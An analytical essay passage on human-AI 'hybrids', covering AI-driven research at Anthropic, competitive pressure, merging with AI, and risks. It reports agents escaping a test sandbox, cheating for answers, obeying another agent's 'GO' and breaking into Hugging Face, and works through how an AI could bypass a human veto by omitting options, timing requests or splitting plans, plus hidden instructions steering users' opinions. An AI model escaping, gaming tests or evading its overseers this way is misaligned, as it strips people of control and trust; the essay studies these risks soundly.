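But people inside software companies may not be the only bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. They can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether customers need more time to find them. If customers are the bottleneck, a software company run entirely by AI would face the same problem.

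### Is AI research in a cyborg period?

The most detailed figures on AI research come from Anthropic, and most of them are self-reported. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure. Developed by the research institute Epoch AI, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

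Anthropic based these figures on its own records, including messages between staff. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to that of employees. But even an accurate figure would show only how much of the work AI does, not whether people improve that work. AL4 could include both hybrids and standalone AI, because one supervisor might redirect a task halfway through while another just collects the result.

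METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, using unpublished results and staff interviews. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that this could soon change.

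This is what a cyborg period would look like, but much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic could censor the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR therefore warned readers that they would have to rely on its judgement more than usual.

In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. If they were roughly right, most of that gain did not carry through to the finished models, much as in the GitHub data. Limited computing power could explain this just as well as slow human decisions. The employees may also have misjudged their own speed. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, partly for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

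A better test of standalone AI is to give it a research project and judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

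The agents proposed approaches much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

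A human supervisor might have prevented several of these failures with very little work, for instance by telling an agent to start again with better data. Open-ended research therefore looks like a field where hybrids could beat standalone AI. But Kirgis and colleagues didn't test a hybrid, and they studied only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

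Agents do much better when someone else has defined success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

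Different parts of AI research may therefore be in different periods. Running experiments towards a fixed goal could already be close to its AI period, while choosing the goal still depends on people. Anthropic agrees that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals, but has some evidence that they are shrinking. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a session off course, and asked several Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than people overall.

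Anthropic argues that research could accelerate greatly even if AI never learned to choose good problems, because setting the direction is less than a tenth of the work. By Amdahl's law, a human share of 5 per cent would still let research go up to 20 times faster. Anthropic also describes a future in which people still set directions and judge results, but 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The work would then take at most 1 per cent of the human labour it would once have required, or 0.1 per cent in the larger case.

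People at Anthropic are already short of attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only the agents that staff used interactively. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead of reading it all, many now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents.

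Human attention is even scarcer in monitoring. Mint reports that software checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it happens, while a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 a week reach a person.

The budget test also suggests a cyborg period. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports figures Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator before its planned stock market listing. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, overtook its spending on staff, excluding shares. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. This comparison overstates Claude's share of Anthropic's spending, because running Claude presumably costs Anthropic less than it charges customers.

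But Anthropic's headcount also grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If Anthropic could replace its researchers with more copies of Claude, it would have little reason to keep recruiting them, though some of the growth will have been in sales and other jobs outside research. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring, and that managers increasingly looked for judgement over technical expertise.

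### Would competition remove people?

If people became a net cost in some field, companies might still keep them for a while out of habit or preference. How long they did so would depend on how much it hurt the companies' ability to compete.

Several writers expect hybrids to be at a severe competitive disadvantage. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined software minds that could buy skills such as arithmetic or language from specialised modules for less than it would cost to maintain their own. Minds that outsourced more would do better, and eventually the successful ones might contain nothing conscious. He thought preventing such outcomes might require an authority able to coordinate the whole world.

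Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection as companies and armies compete to use the most effective ones. Those conditions are variation, a way for traits to persist from one generation to the next, and differences in success. An organisation that insisted that people make its decisions would lose to one that didn't, even if the people in both would rather stay involved.

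*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. Institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI took over these roles, that incentive would weaken, even if nobody wanted it to and each step seemed sensible.

The company that He and colleagues studied is a small example of this pressure. People couldn't review code fast enough to meet the company's target, and in just over a year the share of changes that any human reviewed fell by about a quarter.

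However, selection might favour hybrids if it acted on whole organisations. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* compares this to cases in evolution where separate individuals merged into a more complex one. Businesses rarely reproduce today, because training staff and transferring an organisation's structure takes a lot of resources. AI agents would make reproduction easier, since a company could copy them with what they had learned and hire people only where it needed them. If mixed organisations were more intelligent than human ones, they would spread, and their human and AI members would come to depend on each other.

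Schönfeldt calls these results preliminary, and the argument compares mixed organisations only with those staffed entirely by people. If mixed organisations were compared with standalone AI, the same argument might favour the AI. Hiring and training would be the slowest part of copying a mixed organisation, so versions that needed fewer people could spread faster. Selection would keep people only where they did something that AI couldn't do more cheaply.

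So far, companies seem to be reducing hiring more than dismissing people. In November 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its business customers, which HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarises in Japanese. Employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two companies, though five reported dismissing people who refused to use AI. About two-thirds had hired fewer people because of AI, while ten had hired more. Anthropic sells AI to these companies and conducted the interviews itself, so the sample isn't representative.

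One of the customers, a law firm, found that its junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts. It now pairs them with senior lawyers to correct the drafts together. This should help the firm keep training people who can improve on the AI's work, but senior lawyers' time is expensive. A competitor could avoid that cost and hope that AI no longer needs correcting by the time its senior lawyers retire.

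Laws could slow the removal of people more effectively than the preferences of individual companies. If every company in a market has to leave certain decisions to a person, this limits the speed of all of them equally, and none has to compete with a fully automated rival. The protection is weaker when foreign companies can sell into the market under looser rules, or when people approve decisions without reading them.

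Liability makes mistakes more expensive for the company responsible, so it strengthens the argument about rework. But it favours human involvement only if people reduce the number or cost of mistakes. An insurer would have no commercial reason to offer lower premiums for human review if it didn't reduce claims.

Customers' trust may last longer, because some people will pay more for a human therapist or judge even if an AI does equally well. This protects jobs in which customers value dealing with a human, but it does little for programmers or analysts whom customers never meet.

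Ownership gives people power over standalone AI without requiring them to take part in its work. An AI system can't legally own a company, so a company's human owners could insist on making some decisions themselves. An owner with no close competitors could accept the resulting delay, but one with faster rivals might have to step back to stay in business. She would then keep the profits and the formal right to intervene, but she would no longer be part of a hybrid.

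## Whose values would a hybrid act on?

Many people who want to merge with AI worry more about what goals it will have than about keeping up with it. Developers of standalone AI have to instil the right goals, and they may fail. A hybrid already includes a person, so supporters expect it to want roughly what people want.

### The case for inherited values

In the most persuasive version of this argument, someone who already has human values gains new abilities one step at a time. At first an AI assistant finds facts for her. Later it drafts her plans, and eventually an implant connects it to her brain. At every stage she supplies the goals and the AI helps her achieve them. If one step changes her for the worse, the change is small enough to notice and undo. The resulting hybrid might be far more intelligent than any unaided human, yet nobody would have had to write human values down or train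 a machine to care about them.

Strad, a recent graduate who posted about the merge on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects it to tie an AI's motives to people's more strongly than programming could. Strad also doubts that connecting to a superintelligence would give anyone full control of it.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, made a more practical case in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism. He wants people to give feedback at every step of an AI's decisions, so that they have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI. An AI that never plans alone has fewer chances to do something completely contrary to human values. Buterin prefers software in which an artist and the AI take turns improving a draft to the many image generators that do everything from one instruction. He also mentions a proposal to split an AI's planning, acting and interpretation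 of the world into separate components, with a range of people giving feedback between them.

Buterin doesn't think this would be enough for superintelligence, because people using tools with their hands couldn't match a machine that thinks a thousand times faster. He therefore favours brain-computer interfaces, which he expects to cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, suspects that merging is a "vain hope". Buterin says the big question about AI is whether it is the next big tool or "the alternative to man". Wiblin replies that it could plausibly be both.

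That possibility is a problem for the gradual argument. "She supplies the goals and the AI helps" describes a tool, which may be a good description of the AI in the early steps. But by the time an AI can do most of her planning, it might have aims of its own, and the earlier steps don't guarantee that she would notice.

### AI as a new layer of the brain

Elon Musk's version of the hope relies on a comparison with the brain. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, by Tim Urban, describes AI as a third layer on top of the limbic system, which produces drives such as hunger, and the cortex, which does most of a person's deliberate thinking. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that she had solved it, and disagreeing with the AI would feel like being undecided.

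Musk argues that the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them, and that an AI joined to someone by a fast enough link would have no interests separate from that person's.

Urban found this hard to believe even while arguing for it. One night he understood how the AI could be him, but the next day he couldn't explain it to a friend, and he went back to thinking of it as something he would talk to. Even if the feeling had lasted, it would not have been good evidence, because a thought can feel like one's own and still come from a system with different aims. People may also be less suspicious of their own thoughts than of advice, so this feeling could make a bad suggestion more dangerous.

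The cortex is cleverer than the limbic system, yet it spends much of its time serving the older system's drives by finding food, company and safety. Perhaps an AI could likewise be cleverer than the cortex and still serve the person. niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, calls this comparison "leaky" because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. Another difference is that the limbic system and cortex evolved in the same body and neither can survive the other's death, whereas an AI could carry on without its user.

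Urban's own examples suggest that a cleverer layer doesn't always serve an older one. He describes a proposal to separate the pleasure of eating from nutrition, so that someone could enjoy the experience of eating chocolate cake while her body received something healthier. The limbic system would get the pleasure, but the cortex would determine what she was fed. If an AI treated its user this way, she would enjoy feeling in charge while the AI did something else.

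Even if the comparison worked, each hybrid would inherit only its human's values, and some people are cruel. Musk's answer is to give the technology to everyone who wants it, so that billions of hybrids decide the future together. This might stop one bad person from dominating, but it requires each AI layer to represent its user faithfully. If one company supplied the same subtly biased AI to a billion people, the bias would not cancel out.

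### What "merging" could mean

niplav looked for a clear explanation of how merging with AI would make it safe and couldn't find one. The essay therefore works through several possible designs. niplav is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, but the list is useful because it replaces a vague word with arrangements that can be examined.

In one design, the person supplies the values. The AI shows her possible outcomes, an implant reads how much she would like each, and the AI looks for ways to reach the ones she rates highest. Even an AI with no goals of its own could misread her, because the brain probably doesn't store final aims separately from habits and means to an end. For example, if she wants money because she wants to feel secure, the AI might make her rich but leave her anxious.

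An AI with its own goals could do worse, because it would choose which outcomes to show her. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans and the AI shows her the three that best serve its goals. By Ashby's measure, selecting one plan from 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The AI supplies 8.4 of them by picking the three, and her choice among those supplies the other 1.6. Her ratings would be sincere and the AI would respect them, but she would have little influence on the result.

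Another design has people do the parts of an AI's thinking that developers consider most likely to cause trouble. In niplav's example, people with implants would plan years ahead while the AI handled immediate tasks, which would give it less opportunity to pursue a long scheme. Alternatively, people could do all the reasoning about other people and societies, so that the AI never learned how to predict them.

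This seems the most promising of niplav's designs, because it tries to prevent a dangerous ability from developing instead of asking someone to control it afterwards. But it depends on keeping the ability out of the AI. A system that carries out thousands of short tasks might learn to plan further ahead because that makes it better at them. The human planners would also rely on the AI to inform them about what was happening and to carry out their plans, and an AI with other goals could influence both.

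The person could also have the power to veto any action before the AI takes it. niplav includes this design mostly for completeness, because an AI whose plans the person might block would have a strong reason to take that power away.

A BCI might help with any of these designs by letting a person follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and spot suspicious thoughts, such as an attempt to hide messages in that reasoning. But niplav argues that she could do the same with a keyboard, only more slowly. If an implant made her twice as good at supervising AI, her advantage would disappear once the AI became twice as capable. niplav concedes that enough extra speed can make a qualitative difference, but if people have no working method of supervision, supervising faster won't make AI much safer.

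### Would the AI go around the person?

niplav's main objection applies to all these designs. Whatever an unaligned AI is trying to achieve, a person who can interfere with its actions makes success less certain. It therefore has a reason to remove her from the system or make her influence meaningless, just as it would have a reason to acquire money or avoid being switched off. Alignment researchers call such steps convergent instrumental strategies, because they are useful for many different goals. If the argument is right, merging helps only when the AI is already aligned, and then nobody needs a merger to align it.

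An AI's reason to accept a person's veto is stronger when she is more likely to catch it trying to get around her. Suppose the AI values its preferred plan at 100 and the best alternative at 60, and she blocks the preferred plan one time in ten. If the AI accepts her veto, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60, or 96. If it tries to get around her, it gets 100 if it succeeds and nothing if she catches it and switches it off. Trying is better for the AI only if the chance of being caught is below 4 per cent.

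If she blocks half of the AI's plans, accepting the veto is worth only 80 to it, and it would try to bypass her whenever the chance of being caught was below 20 per cent. The more plans she blocks, the more the AI gains by getting rid of her veto. If she never blocks anything, the AI has no reason to bypass her, but her veto doesn't protect anyone.

The AI could get around her without violence or hijacking her implant, by leaving out an option, asking for approval when she is tired, or splitting an objectionable plan into steps that each look harmless. niplav suggests that an AI could even alter its own workings to influence someone inspecting them, for instance by making itself appear to suffer from lack of freedom.

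The calculation assumes a maximiser, an AI that always takes the option that scores highest by its own measure. niplav assumes this too, saying that mathematical descriptions of other kinds of AI are still unsatisfactory. Real systems may not behave this way, which would weaken the argument.

An AI might be content with any expected result of at least 90. If the person blocks one plan in ten, accepting her veto gives an expected result of 96, so the AI has no need to bypass her. But trying to bypass her with a 5 per cent chance of being caught gives 95, which is also good enough, so something else has to determine which option the AI takes. If she blocks half of its plans, accepting her veto gives only 80, and the AI again has a reason to bypass her. Modest aims therefore reduce the danger but don't remove it.

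An AI that does one short task and then stops has less to gain from permanently removing a person. It might still evade her for an hour if she were keeping it from finishing.

The argument is weakest for an AI with a mix of habits and no single aim. A system that has learned from human writing might have tendencies to finish its tasks, please its user and defer to people, and a person's objection could decide which of these it acts on. Much of what goes wrong might also be misunderstanding. An AI that has misread an instruction but is trying to follow it has no reason to resist correction, so a veto would work if the person noticed the mistake.

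niplav's conclusion is therefore slightly too strong. Merging doesn't require a perfectly aligned AI, but it does require one that isn't actively working against its human partner. Within that range, a person could make an imperfect AI safer. The trouble is that nobody can tell from cooperative behaviour alone whether an AI is in that range, since a scheming AI that expected to be caught would also accept her vetoes.

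### Could an AI be part of someone's mind?

The bypass argument treats the person and the AI as separate agents, each with its own goals. Supporters of merging could reply that a close enough partnership would be a single mind. In a line quoted on organism.earth's *Tim Urban*, Urban argues that a person's capabilities make her a cyborg, whether they come from inside or outside her skull.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known defence of a similar idea in their 1998 paper on the extended mind. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that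 if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, and part of his mind is outside his head.

They didn't think that everything a person consults is part of her mind. Otto's notebook meets several conditions, which an AI assistant supplied by a company meets less well:

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A company's AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
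| It is reliably there, and he regularly uses it | Yes | Usually, unless the company withdraws it |
| He can get the information easily | Yes | Yes |
| He accepts the information automatically | Yes | Only if he doesn't check the answers |
| He accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there | Yes, he wrote it down | For his own saved notes, but not for most of what the model produces |

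Under the third condition, an AI becomes part of a user's mind only once he stops checking its answers. A careful user who checks them is treating the AI as an adviser. The kidney specialists often ignored GPT-5's corrections, so they were not using it as Otto uses his notebook.

The last condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Otto chose every entry in his notebook, but a language model's contents come from its training data and the company's decisions, and an update can change its answers overnight without the user's involvement. But Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition is necessary, and ordinary memory doesn't always meet it, since people pick up beliefs without deciding to and their memories change without their choosing it.

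Solé and colleagues agree that the boundary of a hybrid is often unclear, but they describe people and AI in close partnerships as distinct but tightly coupled agents. That describes today's assistants and their users better than calling them a single mind does, although a user's saved notes may be a genuine extension of her memory.

An AI could meet all the conditions and still not share its user's values. If someone secretly changed the museum's address in Otto's notebook, Otto would have a false belief about where the museum is. If the extended mind thesis is true, tampering with such a device is tampering with a person, so it matters more who controls the device. Buterin touches on this in his 80,000 Hours interview when he discusses software that protects people from scams. He argues that the makers of applications often have an interest in exploiting their users. He would like to see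 companies whose income depends on users' long-term satisfaction and that would act for them much as a defence lawyer does.

### Should alignment apply to the pair?

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that AI has already become part of how people think, so researchers should try to align the whole human-AI system. They call their approach cognitive co-regulation. People would keep responsibility for goals and moral judgements, AI would find patterns and explore possibilities, and each would limit the other.

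Gutoreva and colleagues worry mainly that people let AI decide what they should believe. A search engine shows its user several competing sources, which she has to compare. A chatbot searches, compares and summarises for her, then gives her one fluent answer. She feels she understands because she always has an explanation, but she may have lost the means to check it. Gutoreva and colleagues also draw on a proposal called "System 0", according to which AI influences people before they start to deliberate. For instance, a recommendation system selects what someone sees before she starts thinking about it.

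The veto design has a real weakness because a person can only veto what she notices, and the AI may control that. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that ordinary supervision fails for the same reason. During a long task, an AI agent can change how its supervisor thinks about the task before she can intervene.

However, Gutoreva and colleagues go too far in claiming that constraining AI from outside can't make it safe. Many AI agents work for hours without human involvement, and these agents aren't part of anyone's self. The researchers also recommend that AI systems show their sources, admit uncertainty, make comparison easy and prompt users to verify answers when the stakes are high. These features look a lot like outside constraints, because a company or regulator would have to impose them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that it may apply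 only to sustained use or particular kinds of task.

One of their proposed measures also shows how difficult the problem is. It gauges how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much one partner's choices reveal about the other's. If both repeatedly choose between two options and pick each half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit per decision when they always agree and about 0.53 bits when they agree 90 per cent of the time. But the measure is symmetrical, so it gives the same number whether the AI has learned what the person wants or the person has learned to want what the AI suggests.

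### Influence from AI to person

To find out which way the influence runs, researchers have to change what the AI suggests and see whether people follow. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that did this with 1,506 people. The researchers asked each participant to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned participants to write without help, with an assistant that favoured social media, or with one that opposed it.

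The assistant ran on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Whenever a participant paused for three-quarters of a second, it suggested a continuation of her text in grey, which she could accept word by word. Hidden instructions told the model which side to take. Afterwards, participants answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged which opinions the posts expressed.

The assistant's opinion considerably affected both what participants wrote and the beliefs they reported in the survey. The effect on the posts isn't surprising, since accepting a suggestion is easier than composing a sentence. The effect on the survey is more worrying, because participants answered it without help. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". The AI makes some opinions easier to express than others, without giving its user an argument to accept or reject.

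The experiment was well designed to detect an effect. The two assistants differed only in the opinion they favoured, so having an assistant can't explain a difference between those groups. The researchers also left a gap between the writing task and the main survey question to make participants less likely to give the answer they thought was expected.

But Jakesch and colleagues gave the AI a strong slant to learn how much influence was possible, and they chose a topic on which few people would have entrenched views. An assistant with a milder slant might have much less influence, especially on a subject such as abortion or religion. The survey followed the writing task, so the results don't show whether participants still held their new opinions a week later. People who use an AI every day would meet the same slant repeatedly, which could strengthen its effect or teach them to recognise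 it.

Participants may also have persuaded themselves. Someone who has just published five sentences against social media may adjust her opinion to match them, wherever they came from. This explanation is hardly more reassuring for a hybrid, because the AI would still have affected her views by affecting her words.

Participants also influenced the assistant. When they argued strongly against its position, early versions started to agree with them. To keep the assistant on its side of the debate, the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. The model's tendency to follow the person without that instruction offers some support for the hope that AI will take on its user's values. But the experiment also shows that whoever writes the instructions can reverse this tendency without the user seeing that anything has changed.

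A model can influence its users without anyone intending it, because, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, it can acquire opinions by accident. They cite small audits in which GPT-3's values were closer to dominant American values than to those of other cultures. Human co-authors also influence the people they write with, but in different directions, whereas one popular model could influence all its users in the same direction.

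In the kidney trial, by contrast, specialists were too reluctant to change their minds, even when GPT-5 was right. This may be because they had expert knowledge and had already committed to an answer, whereas the writers were dealing with a matter of opinion and formed their view while the assistant was making suggestions.

If that is right, hybrids are most vulnerable when people decide what they want, which looked like the largest and most durable human contribution. An architect's client who works out her preferences by rejecting designs is forming an opinion in much the same way as the writers did. An AI that slightly favoured certain designs could change what she wanted, and she would sincerely approve of the result.

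As a simple precaution, people could record their own view before they see the AI's. The kidney specialists did this, and it probably helped them reject its errors, though it may also have made them ignore its good advice. This is less practical for someone with an implant that offers suggestions as she thinks, because she may never form a view without the AI's influence.

### Would an enhanced person still be herself?

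Even if the AI never influenced a person, greater intelligence might change her so much that she no longer had her earlier values. The philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether a person would survive a merger at all.

The answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If it is having the same living brain, a person who becomes a hybrid survives the change, since she keeps her brain. If it is continuity of memory, character and ways of thinking, her survival is less certain. An AI that gradually took over most of her reasoning might leave someone who remembered her life but resembled her very little. Making the change gradual doesn't guarantee that she survives, because changes that are each too small to matter can add up to an enormous one.

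Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, considers the extreme case of uploading, in which a mind runs entirely as software. Torres argues that uploaded minds would differ so much from biological humans that they would count as a new species. They wouldn't age, and they could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between individuals would blur. An upload isn't a hybrid, but implants that let two people exchange memories would raise a milder form of the same problem, because it would no longer be obvious whose values the hybrid had inherited.

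For safety, though, whether the person survives the merger matters less than what the resulting agent cares about. A parent might think of merging as death and still accept it if her successor would protect her children just as fiercely. She could also survive in every philosophical sense and no longer care about her children.

Suppose a woman devotes much of her time to helping her home town, and then a device makes her far more intelligent. She might keep this value and find much better ways to help. She might outgrow it because she comes to understand the lives of distant strangers and can no longer see why her neighbours should matter more. Or she might lose it because the device has dulled her attachment to the place. She stops helping the town in both of the last two cases, but when she outgrows the value, she has reasons that her earlier self could have appreciated.

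An outside observer would find it hard to tell these cases apart. Her earlier self might not have been intelligent enough to follow the reasons for the change. Her later self would probably approve of it either way, because she would be judging it by her new values.

Some BCIs might let people change their desires directly. Wait But Why describes the writer Ramez Naam's idea of a brain interface that controls sleep and hunger on a schedule and turns down a craving for sugar. Such a device could help people live by their values, for example by making it easier for someone who wants to eat less sugar to do so, but it might also turn down guilt or the discomfort of dismissing an employee. Each adjustment could seem reasonable to the person making it, but it would also change the person who decides on the next one.

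More knowledge can also undermine values without any tampering. niplav worries that enhanced people might be unable to cope with "ontological crises", which occur when someone discovers that the world doesn't contain the things her values were about. For example, someone who has organised her life around pleasing God and then stops believing in God has to work out what she cares about now. Ordinary people go through these crises fairly often. A much more intelligent person might have several in a year, about ideas that nobody else understands well enough to discuss with her.

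But people's values also change without enhancement. People become parents or lose their faith, and few at 60 want exactly what they wanted at 20. Societies change too, and most people are glad that theirs no longer accepts slavery. Requiring an enhanced person to keep all her present values would protect her prejudices along with her kindness, and would hold her to a standard that no unenhanced person meets.

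This reply is right that change isn't bad in itself, but it doesn't show that enhancement is safe. People's values usually change over years, and friends and relatives can notice and object. People also remain fairly similar because they have similar brains and depend on one another. An enhanced person might change in weeks, in ways no human has before, with help from a product that its maker can alter. Going slowly would give her and the people who know her time to notice a bad change and reverse it. But competitors who didn't wait would pull ahead, and after enough changes she might no longer want to go back.

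## How do the dangers differ from those of standalone AI?

Adding a person to an AI system makes accidents less likely, at least while the person understands what the AI is doing. It also makes deliberate harm easier, because the person can supply whatever the AI lacks.

| Risk | Standalone AI | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended goals | Training may produce goals that nobody chose | Lower if the person really steers, but not if the AI changes what she wants |
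| Deliberate misuse | The AI has to do the whole job by itself | Higher, because the person adds hands, money and know-how |
| Concentration of power | Goes to whoever controls the AI, or to the AI | Higher if a few people direct everything, lower if many have to take part |
| Loss of control | The AI can act and multiply faster than people respond | Lower while the AI has to wait for the person; implants that write to the brain add a new danger |
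| Ease of correction | Owners can pause, retrain or delete the AI if they notice in time | Mixed: nobody can retrain a person, but people respond to argument and punishment |

The table applies only if the person takes a real part in decisions. Someone who approves everything without reading it leaves the dangers unchanged, and may increase them by making other people feel safe.

### What would a person have changed at Hugging Face?

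The best-documented case of standalone AI doing harm dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking problems in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. The agents got out, cooperated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. These cases show that July's attack was not isolated, but they don't give a rate of misbehavior, because the count leaves out the times when agents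 behaved properly.

A person working alongside the agents could easily have prevented much of the attack. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer to their problem by cheating. Many kept going for days because they had read public documents about the test and concluded that the answer alone wouldn't count. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for anything more, so anyone who knew how OpenAI was scoring answers could have stopped them with one sentence.

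A person might also have given up on hopeless problems. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

Some agents even paused for permission. One noted that Hugging Face was outside its task and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A human partner would have been a better authority to ask, if she was available to answer.

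But people at OpenAI did see warning signs and let the tests continue. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced the activity to the board but decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents overloaded and disabled an internal service. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

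These people were supervising from outside, and each knew only part of what was happening. A partner who read the agents' messages every day would have known more, though one in charge of hundreds of agents might have known no more than the on-call staff. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of what staff missed before 7 July comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

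Automatic safeguards might have worked as well as a human partner. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it tuned that system after the incident to detect the kinds of behaviour it had found. OpenAI also found that the software and instructions around its public products can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

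OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because people were too slow to act on the warnings, it eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully automatic.

### What does a human member protect against?

Extinction is probably the danger that a hybrid's human member reduces most, if the AI can't bypass her. A standalone AI pursuing a goal unrelated to people might kill everyone as a side effect. A hybrid that did so would kill its own human member, because she too needs food, air and other people.

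The human in a hybrid has a stake in human survival, but that may not stop her from oppressing strangers or killing a great many of them. Leaders have started many wars that they expected to survive. Someone who thought she could live comfortably with a few thousand friends would have little selfish reason to keep everyone else alive.

Legal responsibility also gives a human member reasons for caution that an AI may not have. The law already applies to standalone AI through its owners. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents. A hybrid also includes a person who made some of the decisions herself and could go to prison for them. That risk would deter an ordinary employee much more than a head of state, and it wouldn't deter someone who was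 willing to die.

Another protection is that nobody can copy a person. With enough computers, a company could make a thousand copies of an AI system in a weekend, but it couldn't do the same with a hybrid that depends on one woman's judgement. This protection weakens as her share of the work shrinks. In an eight-hour day, she can run about eight projects that each need an hour of her attention, or nearly 500 that each need a minute. Having to wait for her makes the hybrid safer but also slower than its competitors, and a company can't remove the delay without losing the protection.

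It is less clear whether hybrids are easier to correct. A company can pause an AI model, retrain it or go back to an earlier version. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of the model mainly responsible. Nobody can restore a person to an earlier version, and the state needs a trial to imprison them. But people can recognize that they were wrong, and their friends often notice when something has changed.

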